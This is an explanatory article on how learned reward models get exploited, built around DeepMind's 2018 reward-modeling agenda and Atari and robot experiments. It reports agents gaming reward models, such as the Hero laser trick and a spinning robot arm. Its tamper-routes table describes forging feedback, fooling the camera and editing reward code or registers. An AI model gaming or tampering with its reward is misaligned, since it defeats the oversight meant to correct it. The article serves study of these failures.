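# Reward model exploitation in DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda: what was predicted and what experiments showed

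## What is a learned reward model, and how can an agent exploit it?

Reward model exploitation occurs when an AI system, trained to earn high scores from a model of human judgment, learns behavior that the model scores highly but people do not want. The problem arises in reward modeling, a way of training AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a measure of success. In November 2018, six researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed reward modeling as a route to systems that act as their users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) presented the approach as a research agenda rather than a finished method, and described this kind of exploitation as possibly its greatest weakness.

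### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, the program that acts, receives an observation from its environment (such as a camera image or a frame of a video game) and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. The reward is the thermostat's only information about the task, so a different reward would have produced different behavior just as easily.

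Games suit this method because they come with a score, but most useful work doesn't. Leike and colleagues point out that ordering food and answering emails have no reward function, and that the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and it is unclear what formula over pixels and joint angles would mean "the table is clean". Simple substitutes easily go wrong. If a robot earns a point for every dish that leaves the camera's view, it can collect points by pushing the dishes off the table.

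People can recognize a clean table without having a formula for it. A person could in principle score every action of a table-cleaning robot, but reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. In reward modeling, people instead judge a small sample of the agent's behavior, and a neural network, the reward model, is trained to predict their judgments. The network then scores everything else. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They also did not need to be able to do the task themselves. A person can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip without knowing which torques make a simulated one-legged robot do one.

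### The training loop

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues, on which the 2018 agenda builds, goes round in four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the software records what happens. Early recordings mostly show flailing.
2. The software cuts two short clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.
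3. The training software fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores as though they came from the environment. Its behavior changes, and new recordings flow back into step 2.

All of this runs in parallel, so the reward model is still learning while the agent trains on it. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

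That choice leaves a gap to bridge in step 3. The person supplies a choice between two clips, whereas the agent needs a number for every moment of its behavior. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians use to infer the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Let R1 be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R2 the same sum for clip 2. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

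P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that a person shown these two clips would choose clip 1 roughly 73 times in 100. Equal sums give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

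The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A predicted reward of 15 is therefore meaningful only in relation to the scores of other behavior. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, rescaled their reward model's output every 100,000 agent steps, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the rewards and the comparisons do not determine that size.

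The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, totaled over all comparisons, as small as it can. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and about 1.31 if the person chose clip 2. The penalty for a wrong prediction is much larger when the model assigned it a high probability. Reducing the total penalty raises the scores of clips that people chose and lowers the scores of clips they rejected. People make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random.

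### Why an accurate model can be a poor target

The true reward measures what the user wants. The predicted reward is the score that the reward model gives, and the agent is trained to raise only this score. In real use the true reward is not available as a number, since anyone who could compute it would not need a reward model. Researchers who want to watch the two diverge therefore use tasks where they do have the true reward, such as a game score, and hide it from the agent. In most of their runs, Ibarz and colleagues also generated the comparisons automatically from the hidden game score, which rules out human error as the cause of failures in those runs.

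Researchers usually check a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how often the model ranks the two clips as the person did. The weakness is that the held-back clips come from the same source as the ones used for fitting. Once the agent trains on the scores, its policy changes, and so does the behavior that the reward model has to score. This change is called distributional shift. Leike and colleagues observe that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. But a reward model should also give sensible scores in situations the agent has never visited, to draw the agent toward good ones and keep it away from bad ones.

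Distribution shift alone would only make the reward model's scores less reliable. It becomes a problem when training also searches for high scores. Suppose that half of the model's errors on unfamiliar behavior are overestimates and half are underestimates. Training steers the agent away from underestimated behavior, so those errors lead to little more than missed opportunities. But it steers the agent toward overestimated behavior. Among a thousand unfamiliar behaviors, one sufficiently inflated score is enough to make the policy converge on that behavior, however accurate the scores are on average.

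Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how large the resulting failure can be. They used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward.

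| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success rate, trained on the reward model | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training does not explain these results. On the reaching task, the agent was trained to raise the reward predicted by the reward model, and it did so by folding its arm and spinning very fast. This behavior received a predicted reward of about 45, compared with about 3 for the policy that had learned to reach the target. Its true reward was about −43, compared with −6 for the policy that reached the target.

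The feeding task shows where such an error can come from. In most of the training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward model could rank nearly all the pairs correctly using either the spoon's closeness to the mouth or its distance along the line of approach. The reward model learned to use the second. The two measures give different rankings only once the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

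This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. The reward models of Tien and colleagues did well on such examples. Lambert makes a similar distinction. In overfitting, the measure is right but the model fails to generalize, whereas an agent that overoptimizes does get better at its measure, which was never quite the right one.

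*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Exploitation only partly explains this. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all outputs nearly the same score was worse for training than some less accurate models, because such similar scores give the training algorithm a weak signal.

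Not every drift in behavior leads to exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model on a judge model's scores while checking all 25,600 sampled answers in each run against an answer key. The answers changed during training, but the average reward never exceeded the actual share of correct answers. Whether an agent exploits its reward model depends on whether the model badly overrates some behavior the agent can reach, and testing the model on held-out comparisons is a poor way to find out.

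### A worked example, with and without new feedback

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot learns to clear a dinner table, and three behaviors are within its reach.

| Behavior | True reward | Predicted reward | Have people compared it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the dishes and wipes the table | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Wipes the table but leaves a cup | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Drops a clean white cloth over the dirty dishes | 1 | 15 | No |

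The reward model makes no mistakes on the behavior that people have compared. Like them, it scores clearing the table above leaving a cup. The score of 15 is an extrapolation. In every clip so far, cleaner tables showed more plain, unbroken surface, and a white cloth shows more of it than any clean table could.

Early in training, the predicted and true rewards rise together as the robot progresses from flailing to leaving one cup and then to clearing the table. Then, while trying out variations, it drops the cloth. The predicted reward jumps from 9 to 15, so training makes cloth-dropping more likely, and the true reward falls from 10 to 1. A clumsier robot that never managed to handle the cloth would have kept a true reward of 10, so greater skill leads to a worse result here. Leike and colleagues call this behavior reward gaming because the agent exploits a wrong score. If the robot altered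 the stored score itself, that would be reward tampering.

Suppose a person compares a clip of the cloth with a clip of the robot clearing the table. The model scores the cloth 6 points higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives about a 99.8% chance that the person prefers it. The person picks the cleared table. The penalty for this one comparison is about 6.0, roughly twenty times the 0.31 penalty when a person makes a choice the model predicted with 73% probability. Refitting the model lowers the cloth's score, say to 4, and raises the cleared table's score, say to 10. The robot can now get more reward by clearing the table, and with further training it goes back to doing so.

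The person has said only that the cloth is worse than a cleared table, not how it compares with a forgotten cup. If the cloth's score had settled at 8.5, above the cup's 8, the ranking would still be wrong, but that would do no harm as long as clearing the table still scored highest. A real reward model also has to fit thousands of older comparisons, and may need several new ones before a score moves that far. If hiding the dishes in a drawer also has an inflated score, the comparison with the cloth may not lower it.

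Without a new comparison, the reward model keeps predicting 15. A reward model that receives no further feedback while the agent trains on it is called frozen. More training then only makes the robot drop the cloth more reliably. A developer watching the predicted reward sees it rise from 9 to 15 and has good reason to think training is going well. Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues produced this pattern.

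The alternative is online feedback, in which people keep judging the agent's current behavior during training and the reward model keeps learning from their judgments. This reduces the distribution shift because the new data comes from what the agent is now doing. It works only if people see the clips that reveal a problem and judge them correctly. It also means that the reward changes as the agent trains, and Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning algorithms partly for their ability to cope with this.

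## What did the 2018 agenda say would go wrong, and what did it propose?

Leike and colleagues expected agents to find errors like the inflated score for the white cloth. In their 2018 agenda, reward hacking is the third of five challenges that could keep reward modeling from working on harder tasks. The other four are the amount of human feedback that training needs, the reward model's poor accuracy on behavior unlike its training data (feedback distribution), outcomes too harmful to allow even once (unacceptable outcomes), and agents that behave badly even though their reward function is correct (the reward-result gap). Leike and colleagues also discuss ten approaches that might help and assign five of them to reward hacking.

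### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. That process includes the reward function, the people who give feedback, the camera that supplies the observations, and the computer that calculates and stores the score. They therefore divide reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward.

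The term "reward gaming" comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small test environments on chessboard-like grids. In one, the agent is supposed to sail a boat clockwise around a track, and it gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile, without going around the track. The computer applies the reward rule exactly as the programmer wrote it, so the mistake is in the rule. When the reward is learned, the mistake is instead in the reward model's predictions.

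The agenda names four parts of the process that tampering can affect. The table gives an invented example of each for the table-clearing robot.

| Part of the reward process | How the robot might interfere with it |
|---|---|
| The feedback that trains the reward model | It submits comparisons of its own in the user's name |
| The observations that the reward model receives | It hangs a photograph of a clean table in front of the camera |
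| The code that implements the reward model | It edits the code so that every clip scores 100 |
| The machine register that holds the reward | It writes 100 into the register directly |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of the video game Super Mario World, in which a player can run arbitrary computer code by making the right moves. In theory, an agent could use this to program itself a higher score. The paper calls existing examples like this one "somewhat contrived". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) labels the case "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent that uses it to raise its score is hypothetical.

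The two problems may need different solutions. A more accurate reward model would give the white cloth a low score, and the robot would stop using it. The same improvement would not affect a robot that writes its own score into the register, because that robot's reward no longer depends on the model's predictions. For tampering, Leike and colleagues suggest strengthening the integrity of the reward model's software and hardware, and of the feedback that trains it.

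The boundary between reward gaming and reward tampering has moved since 2017. Another environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* rewards an agent for the number of tomato plants that look watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered to it, while the real plants dry out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) called this a slightly different form of reward gaming. The 2018 agenda counted interference with the reward model's observations as tampering, following the categories in Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the later division, classing the boat race as gaming and the tomato environment as tampering.

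Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Putting a white cloth over the dishes is gaming, because the camera accurately shows a table with a cloth on it and the reward model scores the image wrongly, while putting a cloth over the camera lens is tampering. Pushing the dishes out of the camera's view could arguably be either, so the number of tampering incidents counted depends partly on who classifies them.

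### Adversarial inputs made by acting

A reward model might give wrong scores because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which contain changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a network to make a large mistake. In most research on these inputs, the attacker edits the input directly, for example by altering the pixels of a photograph. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may not be able to do this, and would then have to produce the misleading observations through its actions in the environment.

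The table-clearing robot can't edit the camera image, but it can move crumbs, tilt plates and cast shadows. Some arrangement of these might happen to get a very high score. The robot could find it by trial and error, without understanding the reward model, and training would then make the behavior more common, as it did with the cloth.

How easily an agent can do this depends on how much of its surroundings it can control. The agenda limits its warning to environments that are "complex enough", and notes that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent that uses the internet through a web browser. An agent that writes text has even more freedom, because it chooses every word of the text that the reward model scores.

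### Telling a loophole from a good idea

Surprising behavior can also be very good. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended AlphaGo's move 37 in one of the games, but it turned that game in AlphaGo's favor. Leike and colleagues want agents to be able to find solutions like this, which is one reason they prefer reward modeling to training agents to copy people, since even a perfect imitator can only do as well as the person it imitates.

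This is also why they consider reward hacking a difficult problem. A remedy has to separate loopholes from creative solutions, and a filter that blocked all unusual behavior would block both. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike compared move 37 with the behavior of an agent in a boat-racing video game. The boat kept circling a small lagoon, collecting points from buoys that reappeared, and never finished the race. In both cases an AI system did something a person would not have done. For Leike, the crucial difference was the goal of the task. Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, which was its goal, whereas the boat was supposed to complete the race.

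That works for these two cases because anyone can state the goal in a few words, but it is less help to an agent whose only information about the goal is its reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* asks how the agent in the tomato example could know that the bucket is a cheat rather than an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant. Both make all the plants look watered and earn the maximum reward, so the information that separates them has to come from somewhere else. In reward modeling, it comes from the user. Several of the agenda's remedies are therefore ways to get the user's judgment of a loophole into the reward model, preferably before the agent has learned to use that loophole regularly.

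### How strong was the warning?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* states that gaming problems are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model". Leike and colleagues are less sure that developers can manage this in practice. They call the matter "arguably one of the biggest open questions" and suggest that it may be where their approach is weakest.

The agenda gives a short argument that a reward function can capture what the user wants. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants, and suppose that H is not empty. Define a reward function r that gives the agent a reward every few steps if its history belongs to H, and nothing otherwise. An agent collects every available reward by staying in H and loses some by leaving it, so the best policy for r produces only behavior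 that the user wants.

The argument proves that a suitable reward function exists but, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't provide a way to find one. In practice, the reward model must have enough capacity to represent r, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly to new situations. The trained agent must also come close enough to the best policy. Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They consider adversarial inputs and poor performance on unfamiliar data relevant to this assumption, but don't think they contradict it.

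The argument also doesn't cover tampering, because it assumes that the agent receives the reward that r assigns. An agent that overwrites the register receives a different reward.

As evidence that agents can avoid gaming in practice, the authors cite successful training with learned rewards in three kinds of environment:

- gridworlds, in work by Bahdanau and colleagues on following language instructions
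- Atari games, in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Ibarz and colleagues
- simulated movement tasks, in the work of Christiano and colleagues and in earlier work by Ho and Ermon, whose method learns from demonstrations

These results show that an agent can train on a learned reward without gaming it. They are weaker evidence about the tasks the agenda is ultimately for, such as software engineering or running a business, where an agent has many more ways to act and a person has a harder time judging the results. The agenda lists the Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues among the successes, but it also reprints their plot of an agent exploiting a frozen reward model.

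### The five remedies assigned to reward hacking

A chart in the agenda matches each approach with the challenges it might address. Five approaches have reward hacking among their challenges.

| Approach | What it involves | Other challenges assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People judge the agent's current behavior during training | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Off-policy feedback | People judge behavior that the agent has not produced | Unacceptable outcomes |
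| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts the results of its actions and scores them before acting | Unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | A learned model blocks certain actions | Unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Agents search for errors in the reward model, and people review what they find | Unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |

Online feedback corrected the white cloth's score in the earlier example. It is hard to know when to ask for it, because judging everything would take too much work. Leike and colleagues would ideally like the agent to help decide, for instance by requesting feedback when the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

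Online feedback can correct behavior only after it happens. Off-policy feedback would let the user rule out the white cloth before the robot tried it. A generative model could produce videos of hypothetical situations for people to judge, but Leike et al. suspect that these videos might leave out important details or make no sense to the viewer. They think descriptions in ordinary language may be more feasible, much as people learn about bad outcomes from stories.

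A model-based agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses these predictions to plan. The reward model can then score a predicted outcome before the agent acts, so the agent can reject a bad plan without trying it. This helps only if the reward model scores unfamiliar outcomes correctly. If the reward model gives the white cloth 15 points, a planning robot will choose the cloth too, and may find it sooner.

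Planning offers a more direct solution to some forms of tampering. Suppose the robot considers editing its code so that every clip scores 100. An ordinary agent that could predict the effect would expect more reward after the edit. If the robot instead evaluates that future with its current reward model, it gives the plan a low score because the table is still dirty, so it has no reason to make the edit. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this method current-RF (reward function) optimization. They prefer it to isolating or encrypting the reward function, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. The method does not correct a reward function that was wrong from the start.

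Side-constraints prevent an action instead of discouraging it with a low reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes them because later rewards can make up for a penalty. If a forbidden action loses the robot 50 points but enables an exploit worth 15 points a minute, the robot is ahead within four minutes. However, people have to understand which actions could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and in some domains they might need help from other agents to do so.

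Adversarial training originally meant training a network on inputs altered to fool it. Leike and colleagues propose a broader version, in which agents deliberately look for weaknesses in the reward model. The user reviews the failures they find and adds them to the training data. Leike and colleagues compare this to a red team, a group that attacks its own organization's systems to find vulnerabilities. They also warn that the extra feedback could cost more than developers can afford.

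The agenda presents all of these as directions to explore and says more research is needed to find out whether they work. It is less consistent about online feedback. A later passage about formal verification refers to techniques that have been "successful for reward hacking" and gives learning from online feedback as the example.

### Uncertainty estimates and the reward model's design

Leike and colleagues also propose uncertainty estimates, which the table above omits, to help with the challenges of amount of feedback, feedback distribution and the reward-result gap. The estimates could be used to choose which situations to ask people about, and to make the agent act cautiously or defer to a person when the reward model's output is uncertain. They call ensembles a very strong baseline. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty.

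Later researchers tested ensembles against reward hacking, a natural extension of the second use. If five reward models give the cleared table similar scores but give the white cloth scores from 2 to 15, a cautious agent would avoid the cloth. A failure of ensembles would therefore be evidence against this extension more than against any remedy the 2018 agenda proposed for hacking.

The chart separates feedback distribution from reward hacking, but the two overlap in training. Many of the errors an agent exploits arise because its behavior has moved away from the reward model's training data. The agenda describes one way this can happen under the heading of inductive bias, meaning a model's built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others. Modern neural networks typically use piecewise linear functions, which continue in a straight line far from the training data, so the predicted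 reward can go toward positive or negative infinity for extreme inputs. An agent that can reach inputs with very high predicted reward can exploit them, although the agenda does not list inductive bias as an approach to reward hacking either.

### Eight claims to check

The following list restates the agenda as claims that later experiments can support or contradict. A report describes results the authors already had, a forecast is about what will happen with other agents or harder tasks, and a hope is about what a remedy might achieve.

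1. Agents learn to exploit frozen reward models. This is a report, which the authors base on what they call preliminary experiments by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues. Applying it to other kinds of agent, such as language models, turns it into a forecast.

2. More capable agents may be more likely to produce surprising unintended behavior. This is a forecast with a counterpoint attached: a more capable agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. The authors add that agents with broad skills may already have learned concepts close to what users want, which would make those wishes easier to teach. Since the agenda allows for effects in both directions, the useful thing to measure is which one is larger.

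3. Better reward models reduce gaming. The authors assert this in principle and hope for it in practice. A fair test would train equally capable agents equally hard on a weaker and a stronger reward model. A higher score on held-out comparisons would not be enough to confirm the claim, as the robot arm experiments of Tien and colleagues showed.

4. Online feedback lets users spot and correct hacks. This is partly a report, from tasks where people could easily see what the agent was doing, and partly a hope for harder ones. It depends on the user recognizing the hack. In a comment on Vika (2018), *New safety research agenda*, the announcement of the paper, Wei Dai objected that human judgment may itself become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, which Leike called an important problem outside the paper's scope.

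5. Adversarial search finds flaws in the reward model, but correcting them may take too much data. The first half is a hope and the second a cautious forecast about cost. An experiment could support both halves at once, if each correction worked but the search kept turning up new flaws.

6. The uncertainty estimates of 2018 are too weak far from the training data. This is a report about deep learning at the time, and the authors cite research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. It leaves open whether better estimates would be good enough.

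7. Dense language data might make unfamiliar inputs very rare. This is a hope, and the authors make it conditional on training data that covers the space of natural language paragraphs reasonably well. They raise it as a possible help with feedback distribution. It bears on hacking because a reward model that rarely met unfamiliar text would give an agent fewer unfamiliar errors to find. It says nothing about errors on familiar text.

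8. Tampering may or may not be a problem in practice. This is barely a forecast, since either outcome would fit it. The authors do say what the answer could depend on, namely how carefully developers follow good principles of software design. Everitt and colleagues went further in their paper on tampering, writing that "we may expect reward tampering problems to become increasingly common" as agents become more capable. Tom Everitt was an author of both papers, and the later statement is the easier one to prove wrong.

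## What evidence did the authors have in 2017 and 2018?

The authors had already seen agents exploit frozen reward models, as the first of these claims describes. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, three of the agenda's six authors, had worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiments. Leike and Legg had also worked with Ibarz on the Atari experiments, published on November 15, 2018, four days before the agenda. The clearest cases of exploitation come from four Atari games and a simulated robot hand.

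### Endless rallies in Pong

To test which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, including online feedback, and retrained the agent. On the Atari games, the full method used 5,500 comparisons, 500 of them from an untrained agent and the rest spread over training. The version without online feedback used 5,000, all gathered at the start. The totals are too close for the amount of feedback to explain much of the difference in results, which leaves its timing. In both versions, a program made the comparisons by choosing whichever clip had earned more points.

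The agents trained without online feedback did poorly. The oddest result came from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies could go on forever, repeating the same sequence of shots. With feedback throughout training, the method scored about 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21.

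Christiano and colleagues blame distributional shift. A reward model fitted only to early behavior captures just part of the true reward, and the agent then maximizes that part. In Pong, the reward model probably failed to learn that scoring is good. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips contain many missed balls, from which the model can learn that missing is bad, but few winning shots.

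Leike, Martic and Legg called this behavior reward hacking in *Learning through human feedback* (June 2017), seventeen months before the agenda, and traced it to inflated scores for situations that nobody had judged. Leike gave much the same account in an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Wiblin asked whether the system could detect that it was scoring unfamiliar behavior. Leike thought this might be worth trying, but his team hadn't done so.

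Pong is a mild case of exploitation. The agent learned only half of the task, and this happened only in some runs. The reward model had also been trained only on early play, so its errors on good play aren't surprising. A harder test would use a reward model that had already guided an agent to a good score.

### Nine games, demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues ran that test as part of a larger study that combined comparisons with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing. Six of their nine games had appeared in the 2017 experiments. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents that explore on their own do very badly at them. An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstrations of each game.

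The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A labeler then compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's own play, each clip 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. The researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons, then trained the agent for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each round. After each round, the labeler compared new pairs of clips drawn at random from the agent's latest play, and the researchers trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far.

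The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that neither network could use it. They also dropped the three-model ensemble used in the 2017 experiments. Choosing clips with the ensemble had worked no better than choosing them at random.

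In most runs, the labeler was again a program with access to the game score. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning provided the labels in the rest. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and surpassed human play in two, Pong and Enduro.

### A new agent on a finished reward model

For the frozen-model test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped giving it feedback and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage because it had the finished reward model from its first step, while the first agent had started with a crude one that improved during training.

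The advantage did not help significantly in any game. In the three hard-exploration games, the new agent did much worse than agents with ongoing feedback. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

| Game | Score with ongoing feedback | Score when trained on the game's own points | New agent on the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No significant gain |
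| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No significant gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No significant gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Exploited it, score far lower |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Exploited it, score far lower |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | No significant gain |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Exploited it, score far lower |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No significant gain |

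Ibarz and colleagues point out that the two columns of scores can't be compared fairly, because an agent trained on the game's own points received a reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. But the scores with ongoing feedback show how far the new agents' scores could fall. The reward model that failed in Private Eye came from a setup that had scored higher than training on the game's own points.

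The first agent ended up playing well, but the second found a loophole. The first agent's reward model kept changing during training, so if the agent came across an inflated score, new comparisons could lower that score before the agent had built its whole strategy around it. The second agent made different random choices early on, reached different situations, and had 50 million steps to search for loopholes in a reward model that never changed.

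The reward model's fit to its own data was a poor predictor of collapse. Ibarz and colleagues measured each model's average penalty against the lowest possible value, which depends on how many comparisons were ties. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the penalty stayed close to that minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the frozen Enduro model didn't lead to a collapse.

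The ties explain much of this. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so most pairs of clips show no points and count as ties. The model can fit ties easily but learns little from them. Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The Enduro model got many of these comparisons wrong but learned to penalize crashes, which was enough for the agent to play well.

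### The spider in Hero

In the December 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described how the agent had exploited the reward model in Hero, a game in which players earn points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent walked up close to a spider, started firing and then turned around, so the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted that the shot was about to hit and gave a reward. The spider was still alive, so the agent could repeat this and collect another reward.

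Ibarz and colleagues give the general cause in an appendix. Their reward models matched the true reward well over long stretches of play but less well over short ones, and an agent can exploit this in games where a reward arrives at slightly the wrong time. The mismatch arises because the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models use to learn from comparisons, uses only the total reward of each clip, so a comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points.

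Suppose killing a spider is worth 1 point. One reward model gives 1 when the spider dies, and another gives 1 when the agent fires beside a spider. On any clip that shows both the shot and the hit, the two models predict the same total and receive the same penalty. An agent that kills ten spiders with ten shots earns 10 from either model. If it instead fires beside a spider ten times and turns away each time without killing it, it earns nothing from the first model and 10 from the second.

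Some clips would reveal the difference, such as one that ends between the shot and the hit, or one in which the shot misses. But a laser fired at close range reaches its target within a few of a clip's 25 steps, and a competent player rarely misses at that range. The network's input was also limited to the latest four frames, about a quarter of a second of play, and included no direct information about which action the agent had taken.

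This makes the Hero exploit different from the white cloth case, where the cloth was new to the reward model. In Hero, the spider, the laser and the agent's position were all familiar, and the reward for firing would have been harmless if every shot had hit. The agent fired but missed the spider, so it collected the reward without scoring points.

### How much do a few Atari runs prove?

Ibarz and colleagues ran each main setup three times, and their published training curves for the exploited games show one run per game. These are few runs for deep reinforcement learning. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that training the same agent from ten random starting points can give widely varying results.

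Exploitation explains the curves better than bad luck does. When training merely goes wrong, the agent usually fails to earn the predicted reward too. In this run, the predicted reward climbed as the true score fell, so the agent was succeeding by the reward model's measure. One such run is enough to show that exploitation can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

Exploitation occurred with two different learning algorithms, which also strengthens the finding. The 2017 agents used a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and the 2018 agents used a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. But the two teams used almost the same reward model, a small image-processing network with four convolutional layers, and clips of the same length from the same family of games. Their results therefore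 couldn't show whether a larger reward model would have had fewer loopholes, or whether a more capable agent would have found more.

The comparison between frozen and online training also doesn't fully isolate the effect of new feedback. The online agents had both new feedback and a reward model trained alongside them, while the agents in the frozen test had neither. A more direct test of the remedy would have given another new agent the finished reward model and continued to collect comparisons.

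Peer reviewers worried most about the synthetic labeler. One reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues noted that human comparisons nearly always produced worse results than the synthetic labeler's, and feared that the labeler was just helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. Another asked whether a labeler that can always tell 23 points from 24 could reasonably stand in for a person.

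The program labeled clips by reading the score, so it never misread one, and the loopholes in Hero and Private Eye came from the way the reward model generalized. The program also supplied most of the online feedback that kept agents from exploiting their reward models for long. That makes the result weaker evidence that human feedback would do the same, because an agent might fool a person but can't fool the program. A person might have caught the Hero exploit too, since the spider visibly survives and Christiano's contractors had instructions to judge only events they actually saw, but other exploits are harder to see.

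### Failures while the feedback continued

Online feedback didn't prevent every exploit in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. They write that a labeler can correct an exploit once it makes up a significant part of the agent's behavior, and their schedule shows why it has to become that common before it can be corrected.

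The number of new comparisons fell from roughly 50 per round early in training to about 5 at the end. A round is almost two hours of play, and five comparisons show ten clips totaling 17 seconds. An exploit that takes up 1% of the agent's time has about a one in ten chance of appearing in those clips, while one that takes up half of it is almost certain to appear. Human labelers compared clips only about every six hours, or some twelve rounds of training, whereas the program did so after every round.

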